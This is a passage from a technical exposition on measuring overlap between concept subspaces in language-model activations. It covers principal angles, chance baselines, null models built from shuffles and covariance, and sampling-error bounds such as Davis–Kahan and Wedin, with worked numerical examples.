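Containment can also be scored separately for A in B and for B in A. In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026) train text encoders that represent each phrase as a subspace, so that the subspace for a broad concept such as "animal" can contain the subspace for a narrower one such as "dog". Their inclusion score from subspace A to subspace B is tr(PQ) divided by the rank of A. It equals 1 only if A lies inside B, and they compare it to the conditional probability that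 something belongs to B given that it belongs to A. For the plane and the eight-dimensional subspace, the score is 1 from the plane to the larger subspace and 0.25 in reverse. Dividing by min(k, l) and by max(k, l) gives the same two values, but here the order of the subspaces determines which one applies.

The inclusion score is an average, so it can be high even if a direction in A is perpendicular to B. The containment gap is the largest distance from a unit vector in A to its nearest point in B. Ye and Lim show that this equals sin θₖ when A has no more dimensions than B. If seven dimensions of an eight-dimensional A lie inside a 20-dimensional B and the last is perpendicular to it, the inclusion score is 0.875 and the gap is 1.

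### Matching the score to the question

Two subspaces share a direction when their smallest principal angle is zero. Ye and Lim point out that the number of angles equal to zero is the dimension of the intersection. Angles between subspaces estimated from data are almost never exactly zero, so in practice a researcher would count the angles below a stated threshold. An average overlap score is a poor substitute for this count because it can be the same whether or not the subspaces share a direction. Two eight-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.125, and so do two whose angles are all about 69 degrees.

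One subspace contains the other exactly when the largest of the min(k, l) principal angles is zero. Projection overlap also identifies exact containment, because it equals 1 in that case and no other. For approximate containment, however, the overlap can be high even when the largest angle is 90 degrees, as the example with the perpendicular eighth dimension shows. The largest angle is therefore the better measure for a researcher who plans to delete the larger subspace and expects this to remove the smaller one too, because a single remaining direction may still carry the concept.

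Two subspaces are the same only if their largest principal angle is zero and their ranks are equal. Overlap divided by max(k, l) tests both conditions, as does the chordal distance with the missing angles set to 90 degrees.

### Scores that barely change between random pairs

Some of these scores stop being informative as the rank grows. Fernandez and colleagues encountered this while comparing two kinds of subspace in the space of a network's weights. One was spanned by the largest weights, and the other by the directions along which the training loss curves most sharply. To choose a score, they drew 50 random pairs of subspaces in 2,048 dimensions and rescaled every measure so that 1 meant identical and 0 meant as far apart as possible. Their averages for three ranks were:

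| Rescaled measure | k = 10 | k = 102 | k = 819 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection overlap | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.400 |
| Geodesic | 0.037 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
| Procrustes | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.338 |
| Chordal | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Projection 2-norm | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| Fubini–Study | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even randomly chosen subspaces overlap substantially when they have 819 of the 2,048 dimensions, and the first four measures rise accordingly. The projection 2-norm and the Fubini–Study distance stay at the end of their range. Fernandez and colleagues call such measures "collapsing" and attribute the problem to their dependence on individual angles. Among hundreds of angles, the largest is almost certainly close to 90 degrees, and the product of the cosines is almost certainly close to zero.

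Product-based distances can also be near their maximum for closely related subspaces. If every principal angle between two 64-dimensional subspaces is 30 degrees, their overlap is 0.75, but the product of the cosines is 0.0001 and the Fubini–Study distance is within 0.01 degrees of its maximum. For two planes with the same angles, the Fubini–Study distance is 41 degrees. The product-based distances can therefore work for weekday planes but not for subspaces the size of GPT-2's attention heads.

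Fernandez and colleagues chose projection overlap, partly because its chance value is simply k/d. Their experiment supports it over the collapsing measures as a graded score, but does not address yes-or-no questions such as containment, which depend on the largest angle. The table of averages also starts at k = 10, where all six measures were already below 0.04, while many concept subspaces have two or three dimensions.

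### Reporting the full list of angles

Recent papers summarize principal angles in different ways. Fernandez and colleagues report the mean squared cosine, and Yamagiwa and colleagues report the sum of squared cosines. Moreira and colleagues use that sum as a similarity and divide it by one subspace's rank to measure inclusion. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) look for concepts in image classifiers by clustering activations and fitting a subspace to each cluster with PCA. They compare these subspaces, whose dimensions can differ, by Grassmann distance.

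Numbers from such papers can't be compared without conversion. A projection kernel of 1 means an overlap of 0.5 between two planes, but only 0.016 between two 64-dimensional subspaces. Some authors also take a square root, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note, which turns an overlap of 0.5 into 0.71. The geodesic distance also depends on rank. A distance of 2 corresponds to a typical angle of 81 degrees between planes, nearly perpendicular, but 14 degrees between 64-dimensional subspaces.

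Overlap and chordal distance can be converted into each other using only the ranks, as can mean cosine and Procrustes distance. No formula recovers the smallest angle from the overlap, or the geodesic distance from the chordal distance, because the three pairs of planes above have the same overlap and chordal distance but different smallest angles and geodesic distances. By Ye and Lim's result, the full list of angles determines every distance between subspaces of equal rank that stays the same when both subspaces are rotated together. The scores for unequal ranks can be computed from the angles and the two ranks.

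The list of angles is also short. Suppose a paper compares a two-dimensional and an eight-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional activation space and reports angles of 12 and 71 degrees. A reader can calculate a projection overlap of 0.53 when normalized by the smaller rank or 0.13 by the larger, a geodesic distance of 1.26 and a containment gap of 0.95. The reader can also see from the angles that one direction of the plane lies almost inside the larger subspace and the other lies mostly outside it, which none of these scores shows alone.

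There are two reasonable objections to reporting only the angles. They give every direction equal weight, whether it carries most of the activation variance or almost none, so a paper may need a variance-weighted score as well. There can also be too many angles to read. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and 9,504 pairs in which one head comes from an earlier layer than the other. Each pair has 64 angles, so a single score is needed to rank the pairs. For the few dozen pairs that the ranking picks out, a plot of the sorted angles takes little space and shows whether the two subspaces share a few directions or are slightly tilted from each other in all 64.

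## Overlap expected between random subspaces

The overlap expected by chance depends on the null model, which is the rule for drawing unrelated subspaces. The simplest rule makes every k-dimensional subspace of activation space equally likely. Aubrun calls this distribution the Haar measure and samples from it by taking the span of k vectors, each with d independent standard normal coordinates. This works because rotating the vectors doesn't change their distribution.

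### The mean overlap

Let the k columns of U be an orthonormal basis of a fixed subspace, and the l columns of V an orthonormal basis of a uniformly random one. Each column v of V is a unit vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. Its d squared coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so that average is 1/d. The same holds in a coordinate system whose first k axes span the fixed subspace. Projecting v onto that subspace therefore keeps k/d of its squared length on average. Adding over the l columns gives

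E‖U^T V‖_F² = kl/d.

Dividing by min(k, l) gives the mean projection overlap, max(k, l)/d.

The formula holds even if only one of the two subspaces is random, so it also applies to a real concept subspace compared with a random one. For a given d, the chance overlap depends only on the larger rank. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, a plane and an eight-dimensional subspace have the same chance overlap as two eight-dimensional subspaces, 8/4,096 or about 0.002. If the score divides by max(k, l) instead, the chance overlap is min(k, l)/d.

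For two random subspaces of equal rank k, the standard deviation of the overlap is about √2/k times its mean, as long as k is much smaller than the dimension d of the full space. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have a mean overlap of 0.0039, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. For planes in the same space, the mean is 0.0005 and the standard deviation is also 0.0003, so an overlap of three times the mean is not especially rare.

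### The spread of the angles

If θ is the angle between two random lines in d dimensions, sin² θ follows a Beta distribution with parameters (d − 1)/2 and 1/2, an exact result that Bar and Wells (2021) use in *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry*. They also cite a bound showing that the share of random directions with a cosine of at least ε to a given direction is at most exp(−dε²/2). In 4,096 dimensions, this means that fewer than one direction in 700 million has a cosine of 0.1 or more.

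For larger subspaces, Aubrun derives the distribution of all the principal angles in the limit where k, l and d grow together. Write a = k/d and b = l/d. The squared cosines of the nonzero angles then lie between the two values of

a + b − 2ab ± 2√(ab(1 − a)(1 − b)).

For equal ranks the lower value is 0 and the upper one is 4a(1 − a). If a is at most 1/2, the angles have the density

√(4a(1 − a) − cos² θ) / (πa sin θ).

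When k is much smaller than d, the density of the cosine c simplifies to √(4a − c²)/(πa), where a = k/d. It has the shape of a quarter circle and ends at c = 2√a. The mean cosine is 8√a/(3π), or 0.849√a. For k = 16 and d = 4,096, √a is 0.0625, so the mean cosine is about 0.053 and the largest is about 0.125. The mean squared cosine is still a, or 0.0039.

The upper limit on the cosine also gives the smallest angle, 90° − 2 arcsin √(k/d). The table gives the limiting values for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096.

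| d | k | Chance overlap | Mean cosine | Largest cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.043 | 0.102 | 84.1° |
| 768 | 8 | 0.0104 | 0.087 | 0.203 | 78.3° |
| 768 | 16 | 0.0208 | 0.123 | 0.286 | 73.4° |
| 768 | 64 | 0.0833 | 0.247 | 0.553 | 56.4° |
| 768 | 256 | 0.3333 | 0.508 | 0.943 | 19.5° |
| 4,096 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 87.5° |
| 4,096 | 8 | 0.0020 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 84.9° |
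| 4,096 | 16 | 0.0039 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 82.8° |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.0156 | 0.106 | 0.248 | 75.6° |
| 4,096 | 256 | 0.0625 | 0.214 | 0.484 | 61.0° |

The smallest angle falls quickly as k grows, because larger subspaces contain more pairs of directions to choose from. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's activation space contain directions only about 20 degrees apart. A small angle between the closest directions is therefore weak evidence that two concepts share directions, unless both subspaces have few dimensions.

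The formulas are less accurate at very low rank. For two random planes in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest angle averages 88.4 degrees, not the 87.5 the formula gives, and the mean cosine is about 5 per cent below the table's value. For a concept subspace of two or three dimensions, simulating a few thousand random pairs is better than relying on the formulas.

When both subspaces fill half of the space, the limiting distribution of the principal angles is uniform between 0 and 90 degrees. When their ranks are very unequal, the angles fall in a narrow range. For example, the limiting formula gives a range of 48 to 55 degrees for all the angles between random subspaces of 16 and 1,600 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space.

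An exact result at finite k and d exists for the largest angle alone. *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces* (Absil, Edelman and Koev, 2006) gives the probability that this angle is below θ, using a hypergeometric function multiplied by (sin θ)^(k(d − k)). For planes in 4,096 dimensions the exponent is 8,188, so the probability is tiny unless θ is very close to 90 degrees. For k = 16 in the same space, the largest angle is typically about 89.9 degrees. A largest angle of 80 degrees would therefore be far smaller than expected by chance, even though the two directions that form it are nearly perpendicular.

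### Checking the formulas against published baselines

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, simulated random subspaces at several ranks, which provides an independent check. They studied small networks that learn modular arithmetic and begin to generalize long after memorizing their training data, a delay known as grokking. Their baselines are mean cosines, often at ranks too large for the 0.849 rule. Integrating Aubrun's density gives a formula that works up to k = d/2:

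mean cosine = (sin φ − φ cos φ)/(πa), where φ = arccos(1 − 2a).

For rank 60 in 194 dimensions, the formula gives 0.488 and simulation gives 0.487. For rank 89 in 194 dimensions, both give 0.606. Two rank-89 subspaces in 128 dimensions must share at least 50 dimensions. Counting those 50 as cosines of 1 and applying the formula to the other 39 gives 0.774, compared with 0.773 in simulation. A reported baseline of 0.248 in the 128-dimensional residual stream of a small transformer matches the 0.849 rule at rank 11.

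These baselines change how several results should be interpreted. Mehendale and Chopra trained one network repeatedly from different random starting weights and compared the leading 60 input directions of the first weight matrix across runs. The mean cosine of 0.466 was no higher than chance, so it is not evidence of partial agreement. In another comparison, they measured the overlap between the leading 89 hidden directions when the network first generalized and the same directions in their final state. The mean cosine was 0.837, only 0.064 above the 0.773 expected by chance.

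Two subspaces can share some directions even when their average overlap is at chance level. In the comparison across runs, about 6 of the 60 directions had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 1.4 expected for random subspaces.

### Attention heads compared with chance

*Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) applied the uniform baseline to the attention heads of two language models. A head's query matrix reads from the residual stream to determine which tokens the head attends to. The paper computed the projection overlap between the 64-dimensional subspaces that these matrices read from, for every pair of heads in a layer, and averaged over the pairs. The expected overlap for uniformly random subspaces is 64/d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream.

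| Model | d | Chance overlap | Mean overlap | Layers more than two standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 768 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 768 | 0.083 | 0.188 | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained | 2,048 | 0.031 | 0.100 | 16 of 16 |

The untrained model's overlap matches the formula to three decimals, so the excess in the trained models comes from training. GPT-2's overlap exceeds chance by a larger amount (0.105 against 0.069 for Llama), but Llama's is a larger multiple of chance (3.2 times against 2.3). GPT-2's overlap also rises with depth, from 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last.

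Xiao and colleagues treat the excess as a sign of redundant heads, but note that the average can't distinguish a few identical heads from many partly overlapping ones. A GPT-2 layer has 66 pairs of heads, and seven or eight identical pairs would raise the average to 0.188 even if all other pairs stayed at chance. Interpreting the excess as redundancy also requires a stricter baseline than uniformly random subspaces. The overlap between two random 64-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 0.0017, so 0.188 is about 60 standard deviations above chance. A much weaker tendency, such as every head reading mainly from the busiest part of the residual stream, would also raise the overlap significantly above chance.

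### Why the uniform null is easy to beat

Most of the variance in a model's activations lies in a small share of directions, so subspaces estimated from those activations tend to overlap whatever they represent. Under the uniform null, random subspaces are drawn from all d dimensions without favoring these directions. Overlap above the null can therefore reflect a shared concept, or merely that both subspaces came from the same model.

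Suppose that 100 of 4,096 directions hold 90 per cent of the variance, evenly divided, and that the rest is spread over the other 3,996. Two random vectors with this covariance have a mean squared cosine of about

Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. This comes to 0.0081, or 1/123, whereas uniformly random directions give 1/4,096. The space behaves as if it had about 123 dimensions. Two eight-dimensional subspaces drawn this way overlap by roughly 0.065, against a uniform chance value of 0.002. An observed overlap of 0.05 would be 25 times the uniform baseline and still lower than one would expect from the variance alone.

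Bar and Wells face a related problem when they test for correlations between variables measured on n samples. If the samples depend on each other, the Beta distribution with the full n produces many false discoveries, so they replace n with an effective sample size fitted to the data. One could also fit an effective d, but drawing random subspaces from the data's own covariance is more direct and requires no formula.

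### Drawing subspaces from the data covariance

Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) used this null in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, a study of neurons in monkeys preparing and making reaches. They measured overlap with the alignment index, which is weighted by variance, but the random subspaces can be used with any overlap score.

1. Subtract each context's mean from its activations, pool the two sets and compute their covariance matrix, WΛW^T, where the columns of W are the principal components and Λ holds their variances.
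2. Fill a d-by-k matrix Z with independent standard normal numbers and compute WΛ^(1/2)Z. Each column is now a random vector with the covariance of the data.
3. Orthonormalise the columns. Repeat with l columns to get the other subspace.
4. Compute the score for the pair, and go back to step 2 several thousand times.

Multiplying the transposed matrix of centred activations by random normal weights gives the same subspaces without forming the covariance matrix, which saves memory when d is 4,096.

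This null also makes it possible to detect overlap that is lower than expected. In a large space, the uniform baseline is so close to zero that almost no overlap can fall clearly below it. Elsayed and colleagues found that preparation and movement occupied subspaces that overlapped less than the covariance predicted, which would have been hard to detect with a uniform null.

Its weakness is that the covariance includes the variance of the concept itself. If weekdays dominate the activations in both contexts, the random subspaces will also tend to overlap with the weekday plane, and a plane that the contexts do share may not show clearly more overlap than the random ones. Subtracting each label's average before step 1 removes the concept's contribution and leaves the variation within labels.

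### Shuffling the labels

Label permutation keeps the activations and breaks their link to the concept.

1. Within each context, shuffle the labels among the activations, keeping the number of activations per label.
2. Run the full estimation method on the shuffled data, with the same rank as before.
3. Compute the score between the two resulting subspaces, and repeat with new shuffles.

The shuffle must move labels between individual activations. Permuting only the day names, for example by renaming every Monday as a Thursday and every Thursday as a Monday, leaves the seven groups intact, so their averages span the same subspace. If several activations come from one document, the shuffle should treat each document as a block, because activations from the same text resemble each other.

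When the estimator spans the label averages, permuting the labels gives nearly the same null as drawing random directions from the data's covariance, because the average of a randomly chosen group of activations differs from the overall mean in a random direction that follows that covariance. The two nulls differ when the estimator treats directions unequally, as a classifier does when it favours directions with little variance. Permutation is then the better choice, because it estimates the shuffled subspaces with the same procedure as the real ones.

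Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied concept subspaces in three language models that do arithmetic. They set each subspace's rank by keeping only the directions among the label averages whose singular values exceeded the 99th percentile from 1,000 label shuffles. To test for overlap between concepts, they instead compared each pair with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same ranks. They counted two concepts as overlapping if their smallest angle was more than 10 degrees below the 5th percentile of the random pairs' smallest angles. Between 78 and 91 per cent of concept pairs met this criterion.

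This null matches the ranks, but its description doesn't mention matching the covariance. If the random subspaces are uniform, the threshold for two nine-dimensional subspaces, the median rank in the study, is near 74 degrees. That angle has a cosine of 0.27, which means that a single pair of directions shares about 7 per cent of squared length. Many of the concepts are also functions of one another. For example, the product of two numbers' units digits determines the units digit of their product, so the averages for the second lie within the span of the averages for the first. The high rate shows that the subspaces are not scattered uniformly, but it doesn't show that the model reuses one representation for several concepts.

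### Surrogate data with matched covariances

Shuffling also destroys any similarity among the labels, such as the closeness of Monday to Tuesday on the weekday circle. Tensor maximum entropy keeps it by generating artificial datasets. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) used such surrogates in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, which compares motor-cortex subspaces across several tasks. The steps for a language model would be:

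1. Arrange each context's activations as a three-way array, with axes for the coordinates of activation space, the labels and the prompt templates.
2. Compute the means and the covariance along each axis. The covariance along the label axis, for instance, records which days resemble each other.
3. Draw surrogate arrays from the distribution that reproduces these quantities on average and is otherwise as random as possible. This maximum-entropy distribution is Gaussian.
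4. Run the estimation method on one surrogate for each context, compute the score and repeat.

The null overlap depends largely on which covariances the surrogates keep. If the surrogates for each context keep that context's covariance across coordinates, PCA on them recovers nearly the original subspaces, so the null overlap matches the observed one whether or not the concept is shared. If the surrogates keep no covariance across coordinates, no direction is favoured and the null overlap moves back towards the uniform value. Using one pooled covariance for both contexts avoids both problems for estimators based on label averages. With plain PCA, though, even the pooled version gives a null overlap close to 1, because both surrogates then have nearly the same leading components.

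### Unrelated concepts as controls

Real concepts can also serve as the null. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) tested whether seven categories of unsafe content, such as violence and harassment, share a common subspace in the text encoder of an image generator. They estimated a subspace for each category from 30 phrases and compared the angles between categories with those in two reference sets estimated the same way. The references were unrelated harmless categories and groups of dog breeds, which should share structure. The unsafe categories were about as far apart as the unrelated harmless ones.

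Comparing against unrelated categories matters here because their formula applies the SVD without subtracting the mean. The leading direction of every category will then tend to point towards the mean embedding of all text, which would make any two categories overlap far more than uniformly random subspaces. Unrelated categories have the same bias, so the comparison cancels it. The method is limited by the choice and number of controls. They must match the categories being tested in number of examples, wording and rank, and 20 control pairs are too few to support a claim about the top 1 per cent.

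### From null draws to a percentile

Every null above yields a list of N scores. The percentile of an observed overlap is the share of null scores below it. The p-value is the probability under the null of a score at least as high as the observed one. Its estimate is (m + 1)/(N + 1), where m is the number of null scores that equal or exceed the observed one. For example, if 212 of 10,000 draws from the data covariance reach an observed overlap of 0.12, the p-value is 213/10,001, or 0.021, and the overlap is at about the 98th percentile. For angles and distances, smaller values mean more similarity, so m is the number of null values at or below the observed one.

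The null must be calculated the same way as the observed score, which is easy to get wrong for individual angles. Ackerman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces*, compare each principal angle with a random direction bound, a low percentile of the angles between a fixed subspace and uniformly random vectors. They tested whether subspaces found in one group of people reappeared in a second group, most of whom were relatives of the first, and in 9 of 11 cases most of the angles fell below the bound. But principal angles are found by searching for the closest directions, while the random vectors are drawn without a search, so even unrelated subspaces can have angles below the bound. For two unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, a bound at the 5th percentile is about 85.4 degrees, and roughly a quarter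 of their principal angles fall below it. Requiring most angles to fall below the bound allows for this, but a claim based on only the smallest angle should compare it with the smallest angles of many random pairs of subspaces.

When ranks are large, the overlap between random subspaces varies so little that a tiny excess reaches the 99.9th percentile, so a percentile also does not measure how much two subspaces share. Rescaling the overlap as (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) gives 0 at the chance mean and 1 when one subspace contains the other. On this scale, the trained GPT-2 heads score 0.11 against the uniform null, although their overlap is dozens of standard deviations above the null mean.

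Comparing every pair of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers requires 496 tests, and about 25 of them would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance alone. Kumar and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the pairs that pass. Ackerman and colleagues, in a permutation test on individual features, use the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 496 tests, that requires a p-value of about 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value with 1,000 null draws is about 0.001, so no pair could pass however large its overlap, and the test needs at least 10,000 draws.

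## Sampling noise and the error of an estimated subspace

Sampling noise lowers the overlap score between estimated subspaces, so even identical subspaces don't get a perfect score, and this effect is separate from chance overlap, the score expected from unrelated subspaces. An estimate from a finite set of prompts differs from the true concept subspace by some angle, so two estimates of the same subspace overlap by less than 1. The shortfall can be large in a space with thousands of dimensions.

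### The Davis–Kahan theorem

The principal components of a set of activations are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue, the amount of stretch, is the variance along its eigenvector. Suppose a researcher collects n activations and keeps the top k components. Write

- C for the d-by-d covariance matrix that unlimited activations would give, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d;
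- Ĉ for the covariance matrix of the n activations, with eigenvalues λ̂₁ ≥ λ̂₂ ≥ … ≥ λ̂_d;
- E = Ĉ − C for the sampling error, and ‖E‖ for its operator norm, the largest factor by which E stretches any vector;
- θₖ for the largest principal angle between the span of the top k eigenvectors of C and the span of the top k eigenvectors of Ĉ.

Davis and Kahan proved in 1970 that

sin θₖ ≤ ‖E‖ / (λₖ − λ̂ₖ₊₁)

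whenever the denominator is positive. The denominator mixes a true eigenvalue with an estimated one, which makes the condition awkward to work with. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replaced it with the spectral gap λₖ − λₖ₊₁, which involves only true eigenvalues. Their version bounds the chordal distance:

√(Σ sin² θᵢ) ≤ 2√k ‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

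Squaring this and dividing by k shows that the projection overlap between the true and estimated subspaces is at least 1 − 4‖E‖²/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁)². Duchi, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise*, use the matching bound for the largest angle alone:

sin θₖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

The factor of 2 comes from removing the estimated eigenvalue from the denominator. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue moves by more than ‖E‖, so λ̂ₖ₊₁ is at most λₖ₊₁ + ‖E‖. If ‖E‖ is no more than half the gap, the original denominator is at least half the gap, and the new bound follows. If ‖E‖ is larger, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality holds trivially.

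### Why the gap is in the denominator

Take a true eigenvector vⱼ that belongs in the subspace and an estimated eigenvector v̂ᵢ that the researcher dropped. Since Cvⱼ = λⱼvⱼ and Ĉv̂ᵢ = λ̂ᵢv̂ᵢ,

v̂ᵢ^T E vⱼ = v̂ᵢ^T Ĉ vⱼ − v̂ᵢ^T C vⱼ = (λ̂ᵢ − λⱼ) v̂ᵢ^T vⱼ.

The cosine between the two vectors is therefore v̂ᵢ^T E vⱼ, the part of the error that links the two directions, divided by λ̂ᵢ − λⱼ, the difference between their eigenvalues. In a perfect estimate, all these cosines would be 0. The sines of the principal angles are the singular values of the matrix of all these cosines, and the theorem bounds the whole matrix at once.

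A tiny error can mix two directions whose variances are almost equal. In a two-dimensional example from *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), the axes are uncorrelated and have true variances of 1.001 and 0.999, but the sample gives both a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.001 between them. No entry of the matrix has changed by more than 0.001, but the top eigenvector has turned by 45 degrees. The same happens with any smaller error if the gap between the true variances shrinks in proportion.

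Now take three axes with true variances of 10, 9 and 1, and keep k = 2. Suppose the sample adds a spurious covariance of 1 between the second and third axes. Then ‖E‖ = 1, the gap is 8, and the bound is 2/8 = 0.25, which allows an angle of up to 14.5 degrees. The actual angle is 7 degrees.

If the third variance is 8.9 instead of 1, the gap is 0.1 and the same error gives a bound of 20. No sine exceeds 1, so this bound is uninformative. The actual angle is 44 degrees. The original theorem does slightly better because the spurious covariance pushes the estimated eigenvalues apart. The theorem's denominator is therefore 1.05, which limits the angle to 72 degrees.

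The variances of 10, 9 and 1 also illustrate why the axes of the weekday circle are unstable. The first two variances differ by only 1, so the bound for the first component alone is 2, which is uninformative, while the bound for the plane is 0.25.

Yu and colleagues show that the constant 2 can't be improved. In a two-dimensional case of their example, the true variances along the two axes are 3 and 1, while the sample variances are just under 2 and exactly 2. This reverses their order, so the estimated top direction is perpendicular to the true one, even though the error is only just over half the gap between the true variances.

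### Wedin's theorem for averages and probe weights

Many concept subspaces come from a rectangular matrix instead of a covariance matrix. The matrix might have a column for each day of the week, holding that day's average activation minus the overall average, or its columns might be a probe's weight vectors. The concept subspace is the span of the matrix's top k left singular vectors.

Let B be the d-by-c matrix that unlimited data would give, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and let B̂ = B + N be the estimate. Wedin's theorem, from 1972, gives

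sin θₖ ≤ ‖N‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖N‖)

if ‖N‖ is smaller than the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁. If B has rank exactly k, then σₖ₊₁ = 0, and *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) uses the simpler bound 2‖N‖/σₖ.

Suppose seven true weekday averages are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions. Individual activations scatter around their day's average with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate, and there are 100 activations per day. Both nonzero singular values of B are √3.5, or 1.87. Averaging 100 activations leaves an error of about 0.01 per coordinate, and a 4,096-by-7 matrix of such errors has a norm of about 0.01 × (√4,096 + √7), or 0.67. The bound is 2 × 0.67/1.87 = 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

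The typical angle is much smaller. The error adds a random vector of length 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64 to each direction of the plane. Nearly all of that vector is perpendicular to the plane, so the tangent of the angle is 0.64/1.87 and the angle is 19 degrees.

Wedin's theorem gives a single bound for both the left subspace, which lies in activation space, and the right subspace, which describes how the days are arranged relative to each other. Their errors can be very different. *An exact sinΘ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) derives separate bounds, which for random noise grow with the square root of each side's dimension. In the weekday example, the left side has 4,096 dimensions and the right side has 7, so the right subspace's error is roughly 24 times smaller, under 1 degree. A researcher could therefore see a nearly perfect circle of days even though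 the estimated plane containing it is 19 degrees off.

### Typical error in the spiked covariance model

The theorems above cover every error of a given size, including the one that tilts the subspace most. Sampling noise is spread over thousands of directions, and only part of it tilts the subspace. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) notes that Wedin's bound becomes loose or vacuous when the gap is no larger than the noise. It proves bounds for random noise that remain useful in that case because they also depend on the size of the singular values.

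The simplest setting with an exact answer is the spiked covariance model, which *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) credits to Johnstone. Each activation is a random multiple of one fixed direction v plus independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. The random multiple has variance s, called the strength of the spike, so the total variance is 1 + s along v and 1 in all perpendicular directions. Write g = d/n for the number of dimensions per activation. As d and n grow together, the squared cosine between v and the top principal component approaches

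(1 − g/s²) / (1 + g/s) if s > √g, and 0 otherwise.

*Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) proves this for any fixed ratio of d to n, including when there are more dimensions than samples. For d = 4,096, n = 1,000 and s = 5, g is 4.096 and the squared cosine is 0.836/1.819, or 0.46. The estimated direction is 47 degrees from the true one, even though the concept's direction has six times the variance of any direction orthogonal to it.

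The Davis–Kahan bound is uninformative here. In the directions perpendicular to v, the true eigenvalues are all 1, while the largest sample eigenvalue from noise alone is about (1 + √g)² = 9.1. The error therefore has a norm of at least 8.1, and with a gap of 5 the bound is above 3. The bound can't fall below 1 until n reaches about 5,400, when the estimate is already within 23 degrees of the truth.

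Below the threshold s = √g, the top component points in a random direction. This threshold is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates it by simulating spikes of strength 1.5 and 0.5 in 500 dimensions with 1,000 samples, where the threshold is 0.71. With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 2.02, so PCA would miss a concept direction with three times the variance of any other.

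When the sample eigenvalue from the noise is larger than the one from the concept, the leading eigenvector comes from the noise. Nadler shows that there is no sharp threshold at finite dimension d and sample size n, but that a single dataset can still show a sudden "loss of tracking" when the two eigenvalues cross.

The observed eigenvalues are also misleading. In this example, the sample eigenvalue of the spike is about (1 + s)(1 + g/s) = 10.9, while the true value is 6. The largest noise eigenvalue is 9.1, while the true value is 1. The observed gap is therefore 1.8 instead of 5, so using observed eigenvalues in the Yu–Wang–Samworth bound gives the wrong answer. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, give a formula for undoing the bias. It recovers the true eigenvalue of 6 from the observed 10.9, which a researcher can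 then use to calculate the expected squared cosine.

The model assumes equal noise in every direction, which isn't true of real activations, so these numbers show the size of the effect but don't predict the error for a particular network. The weekday example satisfies the assumption. Its 700 activations have a spike of strength 50 along each axis of the circle, and the formula gives 19 degrees, the same as the calculation from averages.

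### Noise makes shared subspaces look different

Suppose two contexts use the same direction v, and a researcher estimates it separately in each. Each estimate is a combination of v and a random perpendicular vector. The two random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other in 4,096 dimensions, so the squared cosine between the estimates is approximately the product of their squared cosines with v. With 1,000 activations per context, each estimate has a squared cosine of 0.46 with v, and the squared cosine between the estimates is about 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21.

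The table gives the values for a spike of strength 5 in 4,096 dimensions.

| Activations per context | Angle to the true direction | Squared cosine with the true direction | Squared cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 74° | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 47° | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 4,000 | 27° | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 14° | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 64,000 | 7° | 0.98 | 0.97 |

An overlap of 0.21 is hundreds of times the uniform chance value, so a researcher would correctly conclude that the directions are related, but could still mistakenly think that the contexts share the concept only weakly.

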